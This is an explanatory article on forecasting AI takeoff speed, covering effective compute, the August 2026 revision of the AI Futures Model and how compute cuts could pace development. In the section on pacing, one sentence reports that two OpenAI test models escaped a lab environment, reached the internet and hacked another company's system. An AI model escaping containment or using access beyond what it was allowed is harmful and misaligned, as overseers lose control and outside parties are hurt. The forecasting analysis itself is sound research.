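# Simulating the leading AI training run to forecast takeoff speed and the effect of compute limits

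## Takeoff speed, effective compute and the idea of pacing

Takeoff models are mathematical forecasts of how fast artificial intelligence (AI) would improve once AI systems do most AI research. Forecasters first built them to estimate how soon, and how suddenly, very capable AI might arrive. The models gained a second use in 2026, because staff at the leading AI companies began to ask for ways to slow development deliberately. A policymaker considering such a slowdown would want to know early on how much time the world gains if AI companies have a tenth of the computing power.

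If a company's computing power ("compute") were cut to a tenth, the same progress would probably take less than ten times as long, because compute is only one source of progress. Researchers would still find better algorithms, though more slowly, since they would have fewer experiments to learn from. The company could also use the models it had already trained to help with its research. But better algorithms would not make up for most of the missing hardware, because a new algorithm has no effect until somebody trains a model with it, and training takes compute.

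Where the answer falls between those two depends on how much discovery relies on experiments, how quickly the good ideas run out, and how long an idea takes to reach a finished AI model. These factors interact and change as AI takes over more of the work, so the answer is hard to estimate without modeling them together. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, gives a median estimate of a takeoff about six times slower.

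An earlier paper on a related problem, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), links compute to "time horizon", the length of the tasks, measured in human working time, that an AI system can complete. The paper checks that link within two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, then uses OpenAI's compute spending since 2018 and the company's own projections to estimate the delay from a compute slowdown. The effect of a sudden tenfold cut is harder to estimate when AI systems already do much of the research, because the cut also reduces how much research those systems can do.

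### Takeoff and its milestones

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts. Its speed is measured as the time between two milestones, so an estimate means little unless both are specified. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson gave a median estimate of three years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them.

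The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses different milestones, and the first two concern work inside an AI company. Each has a loose meaning and a stricter one for the simulation. Under the stricter meaning, the AI system is judged as if it were placed in the present day, so the bar doesn't rise as AI improves.

- Automated Coder (AC) is the point at which the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. In the strict version, an AC running on 5% of the company's compute is as productive as the human coders would be with no AI help.
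- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. What a SAR has beyond an AC is "research taste": the skill of setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. It has to match a staff in which every researcher is as good as the best one, on 1% of the company's compute.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work. Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at the same time.
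- Superintelligence (ASI) exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

An AC automates only the coding part of AI research, and human researchers remain necessary until SAR. Forecasters still tend to measure takeoff from AC, because that is when the feedback loop of AI improving AI starts to strengthen. The later milestones are less reliable than the earlier ones, because the model tracks ability at AI research and the AI Futures Project describes its conversion from that to general ability as very rough.

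Takeoff speed matters to policymakers because a compute cut multiplies the length of takeoff. A cut that stretches three months to 18 months would stretch two years to 12 years. The dates also matter. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026 that they all expected SAR to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed things down.

### Effective compute

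Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). The same number of operations can produce a more or less capable model, depending on the algorithms and the data.

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Suppose a company trains two models with the same number of FLOP, one using 2025 algorithms and the other using algorithms that need a third as much computation to reach any given level of ability. The second model has three times the effective compute of the first. If the company also doubled the FLOP used to train the second model, it would have six times the effective compute. The factor of three is the software efficiency, and the unit of effective compute is one FLOP used with 2025 algorithms.

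Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a real example. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b scores far above the company's older GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, although both used about the same amount of training compute. Almost all of the difference comes from software in this wide sense. The word "algorithms" is a bit misleading here, because Epoch AI suspects that better training data accounts for much of the gain.

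Effective compute treats a better algorithm as a fixed multiplier, but some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, so an algorithm that is "three times better" at one scale may not be at another. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project wrote that the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught", and switched its website to show the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. The underlying model changed little, and it converts between the two measures by assuming that each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of index points.

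Effective compute is useful for policy because it treats physical compute and algorithmic progress as separate factors. A government can count chips and limit what companies do with them, but it has no comparable way to limit the better algorithms their researchers think of.

### What a compute cut takes away

Economists distinguish a stock, an amount that exists at a given moment, from a flow, an amount per unit of time. Savings are a stock and a salary is a flow. An AI company's cumulative training compute, all the raw computation it has used for training so far, is a stock. Its training throughput, the computation it uses for training per year, is a flow.

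Say a company has used 100 units of computation so far (the stock) and now uses 100 a year (the flow). A government then cuts the company's computing power to a tenth. The flow drops at once to 10 units a year. The stock stays at 100, because that computation has already been done and the company still has the model it produced. A year later the stock is 110, instead of the 200 it would have reached without the cut.

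Better algorithms complicate this. Suppose that right after the cut, researchers find a method that makes training three times more efficient. The coming year's 10 units will then count as 30, but the earlier 100 units were spent using the old method, and the new one does not improve the model they produced. Multiplying the whole stock by three would give 330 at the end of the year, implying that effective compute more than tripled on a tenth of the hardware. Applying the gain only to computation that uses the new method gives 130. Multiplying the whole stock distorts the result less when computing power grows smoothly, but after a sudden cut, the choice between the two calculations determines most of the result.

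A compute cut would also affect more than training. Research compute is the computing power a company uses to make better AI. It runs experiments to test proposed improvements, runs the automated researchers (AI agents that write the code and increasingly suggest what to try), and trains the frontier models. With fewer experiments and automated researchers, the company would discover improvements more slowly, and less training would delay their appearance in a model. A forecast of a tenfold cut usually shrinks all three uses in proportion, although a real company could rebalance them to reduce the effect slightly.

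This total does not include the computing power used to answer customers' requests. A government could therefore reduce research compute without removing any chips, by requiring companies to use most of their chips to serve customers. Outsiders have mostly had to guess how companies divide their compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation.

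### Pacing

Pacing means deliberately slowing the arrival of AI above a given capability level. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that the slowing applies within some jurisdiction, which could be one country or, under an agreement, many. Both a complete pause and a rule that lets companies continue development with a smaller share of their machines count as pacing.

The term "pacing" comes from an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July. According to the letter, those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and capabilities may then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories argue that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They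 ask the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. By early August the letter had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026), including those of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

The week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company's internal system (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). This scare helped the call for a slowdown. On the day of the letter, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

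Gold's headline goes further than the letter. The signatories ask for the means to slow down but leave open whether to use them, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* makes clear. They also disagree among themselves. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned approach was better than a panicked one.

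Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, interpret the letter as claiming that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that an option to slow down is a good way to handle the danger. They take all three claims seriously, but accept that compute shortages or diminishing returns to research could hold progress to roughly its current rate even after automation. In that case, there would be much less need to slow down. A takeoff model can at least estimate how likely this is, and how much the option to slow down would restrain progress if it did accelerate.

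By the end of 2026 the companies were discussing specific limits. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each company adopt common limits, set partly by pretraining loss (roughly, how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training), and promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed point. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's own loss curve. Kaplan also saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss, including that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Limits based on a measure of capability restrict capability directly, but they are only as good as the measure. A limit on compute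 avoids that problem because compute is easier to measure than capability, but whoever sets it has to predict how it will affect capability.

### The August 2026 change

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed how the AI Futures Project's model treats training. In the old version, a better algorithm raised the leading model's capability at once, as though the company had redone all its past training with the new method. In the new version, the algorithm raises capability only as the company spends compute training with it. The change grew out of the group's research for *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by a decade. Forecast takeoffs became somewhat slower, and very fast ones less likely, because better algorithms now take effect only through further training. The model can also predict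 the effect of a compute cut, which it could not do well before, because it now includes the ongoing use of training compute that a cut would reduce. The AI Futures Project thinks the change improves its takeoff estimates, but Halstead also cautioned that if the model had left out something as basic as the time it takes to retrain, there may be other delays that nobody has thought of yet.

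## How earlier models turn compute and software into a takeoff forecast

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project changed one equation in a design that goes back to 2020, when Ajeya Cotra published the forecast *Biological Anchors*. Cotra used the human brain as a rough guide to how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, then estimated how quickly the industry's supply of computation was growing, with an allowance for better algorithms. Together, these estimates gave a date of around 2050 for such an AI. *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the forecast's main trends as close to constant. Cotra had left out the possibility that AI would speed up AI research.

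Three later models include it. Tom Davidson published the Full Takeoff Model in 2023, the research group Epoch AI released *GATE* in 2025, and the AI Futures Project released its AI Futures Model in December 2025. Newer forecasts have replaced these models' forecasts, but most of their methods are still in use.

### Capability as a product

The basic formula for the capability of the best AI is

E = C × S

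where E is effective compute, C is the raw computation spent on training, and S is software efficiency. When two quantities multiply, their relative growth rates add:

growth rate of E = growth rate of C + growth rate of S

According to Epoch AI figures cited in Astral Codex Ten, the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about 3.6-fold a year in recent years, while algorithms have become about 3 times as efficient each year. Together, these raised effective compute nearly 11-fold a year, or a little over one order of magnitude, and slightly more than half of that order of magnitude came from compute.

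The models differ in what they use for C. The AI Futures Model used the leading company's cumulative training compute. Davidson used the size of the largest single training run and split it into computation per dollar and dollars spent, so that the two could grow at different rates.

GATE multiplies S by the world's stock of working AI chips to get a yearly supply of effective compute, then adds the part used for training to a running total. Using a running total makes a large difference once software starts to improve very quickly.

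### The feedback loop

If C and S each grew at a fixed rate, a forecaster could work out the date of any milestone on paper. A simulation becomes necessary because the growth of S depends on E. It repeats the same steps over and over, each time moving forward a little:

1. Multiply C by S to get the capability of the best AI.
2. Work out from that capability which research tasks AI can do.
3. Add the AI's work to that of the human researchers to get total research effort.
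4. Work out how much that effort raises S.
5. Add any growth in C, and go back to the start with a larger E.

How much the loop matters depends heavily on the third step. If AI can do half the tasks in a research project, the human researchers can concentrate on the other half and get through twice as much. Companies can also run far more AI workers than they had human ones, but this helps only up to a point, because the project still has to wait for the human half. In the report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson's best guess was that automating half the tasks would multiply output by between two and eight. Automating 20% would multiply it by at most two, and automating 75% by between four and about 60. Most of the acceleration therefore comes late, when AI takes over the last tasks people were still doing.

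Experiments impose another limit, because researchers must test new training methods on chips, and adding AI researchers does not add chips. In the models by Davidson and the AI Futures Project, even unlimited AI labor can raise research effort only by a limited amount while the supply of computing power stays fixed.

### When progress speeds up and when it fades

The fourth step needs a rule that turns effort into better software. All three models take theirs from growth economics, and GATE's version comes from a law that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the economy as a whole. The simplest form, which the AI Futures Project uses, is

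growth rate of S = R / S^β

R is research effort, which combines the contributions of human researchers, AI researchers and experiments. Its units are chosen so that the formula matches the current rate of progress. S is again software efficiency, which appears on the right-hand side because past success makes further success harder. The fishing-out exponent, β, sets how much harder. It is named for researchers' tendency to find the easy ideas first, as if fishing out a pond.

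If β is 0, the same effort always produces the same percentage improvement. If β is 1, a company whose software is twice as efficient needs twice the effort to keep improving at the same rate, and if β is 0.5, it needs about 1.4 times as much.

So whether progress speeds up depends on whether research effort grows faster than difficulty. In the made-up example below, β is 1 and the first doubling of S takes 12 months. The rows differ only in how much research effort grows each time S doubles.

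| Research effort, each time S doubles | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| Rises 1.5 times | 12 months | 16 months | 21 months | 28 months |
| Doubles | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Triples | 12 months | 8 months | 5 months | 4 months |

If research effort rises only 1.5 times with each doubling of software, progress slows even though AI is helping a great deal, because the problems get harder faster than effort grows. If effort triples, each doubling takes two-thirds as long as the last. In general, if research effort R grows in proportion to S^m, where S is the level of software, the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m−β), so software progress speeds up when m is larger than β and slows down when m is smaller.

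Both numbers are hard to estimate, and m changes over time. It rises as AI takes over the remaining human tasks, then falls as research comes to depend mostly on experiments. Growth in C also matters because more chips allow more experiments and bigger training runs. A company that keeps adding chips can therefore keep making rapid progress even if its software loop could not sustain that progress alone.

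The growth in the bottom row of the table cannot continue forever, because the formula would fit infinitely many doublings into 36 months. Epoch AI's *GATE* therefore sets a ceiling on software efficiency and reduces growth as S approaches it. Once software is halfway to the ceiling, in orders of magnitude, the same effort produces half the growth it would without the ceiling.

The most extreme forecasts depend heavily on how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simulates software progress on a fixed supply of chips, starting when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Ten years of progress fit into one year only if the limit is more than ten orders of magnitude away and the returns to research remain good until software gets close to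 it. Forethought considers it plausible but unlikely that both conditions hold.

### Davidson's distance and speed

Davidson estimated the length of takeoff as distance divided by speed. The distance is the extra effective compute needed to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. Davidson acknowledged that the 20% starting point was fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving vehicles might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

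Open Philanthropy's best guess for the distance is four orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times as much effective compute, though Davidson thought anything from one to eight was plausible. The evidence is thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might be enough, which suggests about five orders of magnitude. Comparing brain sizes and IQ scores among people suggests about two, but this requires what Davidson called "extrapolating heroically" from a 10% difference in brain size to a tenfold one.

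The speed is easier to estimate, at least before AI begins to help. Davidson expected effective compute in the largest run to grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, as companies moved a larger share of the world's AI chips into a single run. Growth would then drop to about 0.4 once they could not increase that share any further. The estimate of takeoff changed several times as Davidson added detail:

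| Version of the estimate | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Rough calculation, with no help from AI | 8 years |
| Full model, with AI's help switched off | 12 years |
| Full model, best-guess inputs | 5 years |
| Median of the simulations | 3 years |

The feedback loop causes the drop from 12 years to five. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* has separate production functions for software research, hardware research, and ordinary goods and services. AI speeds up all three by gradually taking over tasks in each.

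The last drop, from five years to three, comes from uncertainty about the inputs. Epoch AI, which wrote the code, drew 10,000 sets of inputs for *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. In many of them, human-level AI was fairly easy to train, which rules out a long distance and brings the median down to about four years. Allowing AI research to be easier to automate than other work lowers it by roughly another year.

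The simulated takeoff times varied widely around the median. One simulation in ten gave a takeoff of under ten months, and one in ten gave more than 12 years. Davidson then widened the range by hand, to between about four months and 20 years, partly because the model did not include delays for training and deploying new AI systems.

Software progress was the least accurate input. Davidson followed Cotra in assuming that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency roughly tripled each year. Both were close on spending and the price of computation. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra relied mainly on one study of how much computation later image-recognition systems needed to match one from 2012. That task had become easy and researchers had already made most of the available gains on it, while many more remained at the frontier.

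The Full Takeoff Model originally predicted human-level AI in about 2040. The AI Futures Project reports that the model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s with updated figures for compute and algorithms.

### The economy around the loop

Training runs can keep growing only if someone funds them. In Davidson's model, spending jumps after investors "wake up" to AI's potential, when AI could readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. It then grows at rates Davidson chose, plus whatever the growing economy adds. GATE instead calculates investment by imagining a planner who divides the world's output among consumption, AI and other investments to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

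This creates a wider loop around the research loop. Investment buys chips and research, which increase effective compute. With more effective compute, AI can do more kinds of work and companies can run more copies of it. The economy then produces more, and the planner invests part of the extra output in AI. C therefore grows faster when AI is more useful. A forecaster who only extrapolates past spending would miss this.

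*GATE* also limits the growth of compute in several ways. The cost of adding chips rises steeply if the planner adds them quickly, because suppliers have a limited number of specialized machines and a chip factory takes roughly two years from groundbreaking to production. About 30% of the computing stock wears out or becomes obsolete every year. Far in the future, the heat from computation caps the total amount of compute.

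With its median inputs, GATE predicts human-level AI in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project. But its planner invests far more than real investors do. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that the model's ideal investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had committed to their Stargate data centers. The figure is so high because the world pays about $50 trillion a year for human labor, and AI that could do all the work would capture much of that value.

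The world may have been investing far too little, but the standard version of GATE also assumes a planner who knows in advance how much computation full automation will take, which nobody knew in 2025. Epoch AI built an optional version in which investors are unsure and learn over time, which should make them more cautious.

This economic side may matter as much as the research in a decade-long takeoff, but it would matter much less in a six-month one, because hardly any of the new factories would be finished in time.

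### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Model is narrower in scope. It models the leading AI company and its software research. It leaves out automated chip design, automated factories and AI's effect on the rest of the economy, but includes more detail about what AI researchers do.

It also sets the distance differently, using the length of coding task that AI can complete, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The AI Futures Project thought that by 2025 this was better evidence than comparisons with the brain. The forecasters extended the trend in task length to the length they thought an Automated Coder would need. They then adjusted the forecast for a possible slowdown in compute growth, for AI's help with research, and for the chance that the trend itself would steepen. A steeper trend makes sense if AI will eventually beat people at tasks of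 any length, because the measured length must then rise toward infinity.

The simulation uses the same formulas throughout, but the main source of progress changes twice, which gives three stages.

In the first stage, AI automates coding, so researchers can set up experiments faster. The stage ends with the Automated Coder. By then, faster coding is losing some of its value because experiments have to wait for chips.

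The second stage automates research taste. Better taste partly makes up for the chip shortage, because a researcher who chooses better experiments learns more from the same hardware. Taste varies widely even among people. Lifland's median guess at the time was that a top researcher had 3.7 times the taste of a typical one, according to a later update by Lifland and colleagues. How long the stage lasts depends on how good the Automated Coder's taste is at the start and how quickly it improves. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher.

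The third stage is the intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself without human researchers. Progress now depends mostly on how quickly taste improves compared with how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If a given gain in capability improves taste by more than it raises the difficulty of finding the next idea, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even with no new chips and no further improvement in coding. The AI Futures Project calls this a "taste-only singularity". If taste improves too slowly, progress slows down, and the company has to wait for more compute to reach superintelligence. Both outcomes were common in the simulations, and the fastest runs went from Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence within months.

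With Lifland's inputs, the December 2025 model gave a median date of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. Lifland moved this to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain mistakes and training data might run short. The range was wide, with a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after 2085.

For the time between Automated Coder and superintelligence, the AI Futures Project published both the model's results and Lifland's own view:

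| Time from Automated Coder to superintelligence | Model | Lifland's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than three years | 43% | 60% |

Lifland expected a somewhat faster takeoff than the model predicted, largely because real AI systems would also improve chips and factories. Companies with vast numbers of AI researchers could also switch to kinds of research that need fewer experiments. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, thought the model was the best available for an intelligence explosion, but he trusted it less on takeoff speed than on dates because so few people had studied the subject.

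### Old training and new algorithms

One reason for distrust was in the basic formula all along. When C and S both increase a little, their product increases by

S × (increase in C) + C × (increase in S)

The S × (increase in C) part is sensible because it is the gain from doing new training with the company's current algorithms. The C × (increase in S) part is the gain from applying the latest algorithms to training that the company has already finished, which uses no computation. *How slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute* identifies this gain as the flaw in the earlier models, and the August 2026 version of the AI Futures Model in effect removes it.

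Davidson's model has a variant of the same problem. It recalculates the largest training run at every step using the newest software, as though the company could repeat the whole run instantly. GATE's training equation does not have this flaw, although *How slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute* groups GATE with the models that do. The equation adds effective compute to a running total as the planner uses it, so earlier training keeps the value it had when it was done. New software does immediately improve GATE's whole stock of chips, which is reasonable because old chips can run new algorithms.

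The flaw mattered little while both trends were steady. If C grows 3.6-fold a year and S threefold, multiplying all past training by today's efficiency overstates effective compute by a factor of about 1.9. But this factor stays constant, so the growth rate is still correct. Forecasters also calibrate E to the abilities of existing AI systems before forecasting, which cancels any constant factor. Anyone checking the formula against AI progress up to 2025 would therefore have had little reason to suspect the flaw.

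In a fast takeoff, S grows much faster than C, and the error grows. Suppose a company has used 100 units of computation on training, continues at 10 units a month, and has a software efficiency of 1. Its AI researchers then find algorithms ten times as efficient. One month later, the formula gives 110 × 10 = 1,100 units of effective compute, 11 times as much as before. But the company's old model is still worth only 100 units, and the month of training with the new algorithms adds another 100, so its effective compute has actually doubled. At that rate, it would take ten months to reach 1,100.

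The error then compounds because the simulation feeds the exaggerated capability back into the loop. AI systems that should not exist yet do the next round of research and find new algorithms too early, and the simulation applies those algorithms to past training as well. A takeoff that should take many months can shrink to a few.

Some earlier work does account for the time needed to retrain models. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates that retraining makes the acceleration take only about 20% longer in ordinary cases, but the proportional delay is larger when the acceleration would otherwise be extremely fast. If training runs take about three months, a complete software-driven explosion in under ten months is unlikely. It becomes much more plausible if companies have already cut their runs to a month or less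 by the time AI does all the research. Improvements that need no full retraining could also speed up the explosion. In one variant of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, companies use part of their software progress to shorten training runs, which leaves less for making models more capable.

A sudden cut in computing power is hard to model for the same reason, even in a slow takeoff. The cut reduces how much training a company can do each month, but the December 2025 model tracks only the total so far. *How slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute* considers two ways to represent a tenfold cut. Dividing the total by ten instantly makes the company's best AI much less capable, which overestimates the slowdown. Letting the total grow at a tenth of its former rate underestimates the slowdown, because old training still benefits from every new algorithm, and the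 cut slows progress by only about half or less.

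## Simulating the leading model as one continuing training run

The August 2026 version of the AI Futures Model drops the formula E = C × S and calculates how fast effective compute grows:

E′ = T × S

E′ is the effective compute that the leading company adds per year, T is its training throughput, and S is again software efficiency. A company that uses 10^26 FLOP a year for training, with algorithms three times as efficient as those of 2025, adds 3 × 10^26 units of effective compute a year.

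The simulation calculates E by adding up all the training the company has ever done, weighting each FLOP by the efficiency of the algorithms in use at the time. The AI Futures Project describes the change as explicitly simulating the training run of the leading AI model. It is a single run because the equation treats the company as if it had always been training one model without a break.

No company trains its leading model as one continuing run, but the assumption is less strange than it sounds, because training from five years ago adds very little to the total. If T × S grows tenfold a year, about 90% of the total comes from the last 12 months and 99% from the last 24.

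### How the rate of progress changes

The rate of AI progress, g, is the growth of effective compute relative to its current level:

g = E′ / E = T × S / E

A company that has 100 units of effective compute and is adding them at a rate of 230 a year has a g of 2.3 a year. If g stays at 2.3, the additions grow in proportion to the total, as with compound interest. Effective compute then rises tenfold, or one order of magnitude, in a year, because the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3.

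During a takeoff g changes, and the equation for its change follows from the one above. The growth rate of a fraction is the growth rate of its top minus the growth rate of its bottom. Call the growth rate of T × S, the top, h. The bottom is E, which grows at rate g. The relative growth rate of g is therefore h − g, and multiplying by g gives

g′ = g(h − g)

This is the logistic equation, which biologists use for a population growing toward a ceiling, here h. When h is above g, each month's training is larger relative to the total so far than the previous month's was, so g rises. As g rises, the total grows faster, which narrows the gap between g and h, and g levels off as it approaches h. When h is below g, each month's training shrinks relative to the total, and g falls toward h.

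Suppose progress has been steady at one order of magnitude a year, and AI researchers then double h to two. Three months later, g has reached about 1.5 orders of magnitude a year. It reaches 1.8 after six months and nearly 2 after a year. The company ends up permanently about 1.8 months behind where it would have been if progress had doubled at once.

In a faster takeoff, the lag is shorter but has a proportionally larger effect on the forecast. If h rises from one order of magnitude a year to ten, the company loses only about 1.2 months, but at the higher rate that extends the time needed for three orders of magnitude from 3.6 months to 4.8. Both examples understate the lag because they fix h in advance. In the full simulation, more capable AI helps find the next algorithms, so a delay in training also delays discovery.

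### A tenfold software breakthrough

The difference from the old formula is clearest when software improves suddenly. Suppose a company has 100 units of effective compute, constant hardware and a g of 2.3 a year, so it is adding effective compute at 230 units a year. Its researchers then find algorithms that are ten times as efficient.

Under the old formula, the company has 1,000 units the same day. Under the new one, it still has 100 but now adds 2,300 a year, so gaining the other 900 takes 900/2,300 of a year, or nearly five months. After one month its capability has not quite tripled, and that is the AI it can use for the next round of research.

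So the rate of progress can jump, because g depends directly on S, but capability can't. In the example, g jumps from 2.3 to 23 and then falls as the total grows. It is back at 2.3 by the time the company reaches 1,000 units, because T × S and E have then both risen tenfold and their ratio is the same as before the breakthrough.

The calculation assumes that software stops improving after the breakthrough. If software also kept improving tenfold a year, the tenfold gain would take about 3.4 months. The same gain would have taken a year at the old steady rate, without the breakthrough.

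### Restarts and the length of real runs

Companies sometimes have to start training from scratch, for instance to use a new architecture (the basic design of the network). The new model starts with no effective compute. Redoing all past training with today's chips and algorithms takes E / (T × S), which equals 1/g. If effective compute is growing by one order of magnitude a year, that is 5.2 months, and it gets shorter as progress speeds up.

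The same expression appears in *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), which considers a company that wants the best possible model by a fixed deadline. The company can start early and train for longer, or wait and use better chips and algorithms. If it can't change its chips or algorithms during the run, the best length is one divided by the combined growth rate of everything that improves while it waits. If only hardware improves, that is about 3.6 years. Including growth in budgets and better algorithms shortens it to 6.5 months. In a case added in May 2026, the company can install new chips during the run but has to keep its original algorithms, and the best length is about ten months.

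On a steady trend, a company that always restarts, and always picks the best run length, has about 37% of the effective compute that a continuing run would give it. This share stays constant, so the single-run assumption overstates the company's effective compute but not its growth rate, and calibration cancels the overstatement.

A restart causes a much longer delay if compute has fallen below its trend. If a company loses nine-tenths of its compute and then has to start from scratch, the delay grows from 5.2 months to 52 unless better algorithms shorten it. The simulation leaves out this delay, so it probably underestimates how much a compute cut slows progress.

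Data on real training runs gives some idea of how well 5.2 months fits. These are some of the large language models in a dataset from Epoch AI:

| Model | Published | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 15 days |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 64 days |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 95 days |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 100 days |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 89 days |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 90 days |

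Three months is somewhat shorter than 5.2 months. A few systems took much longer than three months, including Falcon-180B, which trained for 180 days, and the game-playing system OpenAI Five, which trained for 296. Across all notable models since 2010, excluding those fine-tuned from an existing model, training runs have lengthened by about 20% a year.

Training runs at the frontier have lengthened faster. *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027* (Emberson and Edelman, 2025), an Epoch AI analysis, fitted a trend to 38 language models that were among the five largest when they came out, and found that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also updated the theory of the best run length with newer growth rates and got a limit of 8.6 months, with a range from 6.1 to 14.2. If the trend continued, runs would reach that limit in May 2027, with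 a range from August 2025 to September 2029. One reason to doubt the trend is that the four most recent of the six models in the table all took about three months to train.

Longer runs also complicate estimates of T. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that compute in frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, partly because runs have become longer. Dividing by 1.4, the yearly growth in run length, leaves growth of about 3.6-fold a year in computation per day of training. For T, 3.6 is probably the better figure, because using the same chips for longer on one model doesn't make training faster. It would be too low if the longer runs filled time in which the company used to do no frontier training.

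The theory also implies that runs should get shorter in a takeoff. If software doubled every month, the best length would be about six weeks. It is doubtful that companies would adjust this way. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, from a 2023 mentorship program between Epoch AI and Harvard students, tested the theory on 95 past training runs. The longest lasted six months, which is within most of the theory's limits. But the average run used a type of chip that was 2.5 years old, and runs on better chips were no shorter, so developers did not seem to be making the trade-off the theory describes. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, said progress in chips and software was too hard to predict for developers to make that trade-off.

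The same members gave some support to the idea of a continuing run, saying that OpenAI had changed hardware partway through training GPT-4 and that researchers may switch to new training methods during a run. If companies can routinely make such changes, they don't have to restart training each time, and the single-run assumption is more accurate.

### Pauses and moving compute into training

T is a yearly average, but companies train their main models in bursts. Suppose the company in the five-month example does all its training in one three-month run a year, at four times the average throughput, and can change algorithms during the run. If the breakthrough comes on the first day, capability rises tenfold in 1.2 months. If it comes just after the run ends, the company waits nine months before it can begin. Averaged over all possible breakthrough dates, the tenfold gain takes about 5.4 months,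 compared with 4.7 under continuous training. These pauses slow takeoff a little and make its timing much less predictable, although a company with a breakthrough would probably start its next run early.

The leading company could also train with more of its chips. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of three companies' research compute spending went to the final training of the models they released. At OpenAI in 2024, it was about $500 million out of $5 billion, or 9.6%. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

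Suppose training takes a tenth of a company's research compute. After a breakthrough, the company could raise this to half, which would multiply T by five and cut the 4.7 months to less than one. It would have to give up almost half of its other research during that time. The AI Futures Model doesn't optimize the allocation of compute at each moment, so it leaves out temporary increases like this, and in this respect its takeoffs are too slow.

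The possible speedup is smaller than these shares of spending suggest. Final training runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so training probably accounts for a larger share of computation than of spending. A company that already uses 20% of its computation for training could raise T by a factor of only 2.5 by increasing that share to 50%.

### Does retraining block a software-driven takeoff?

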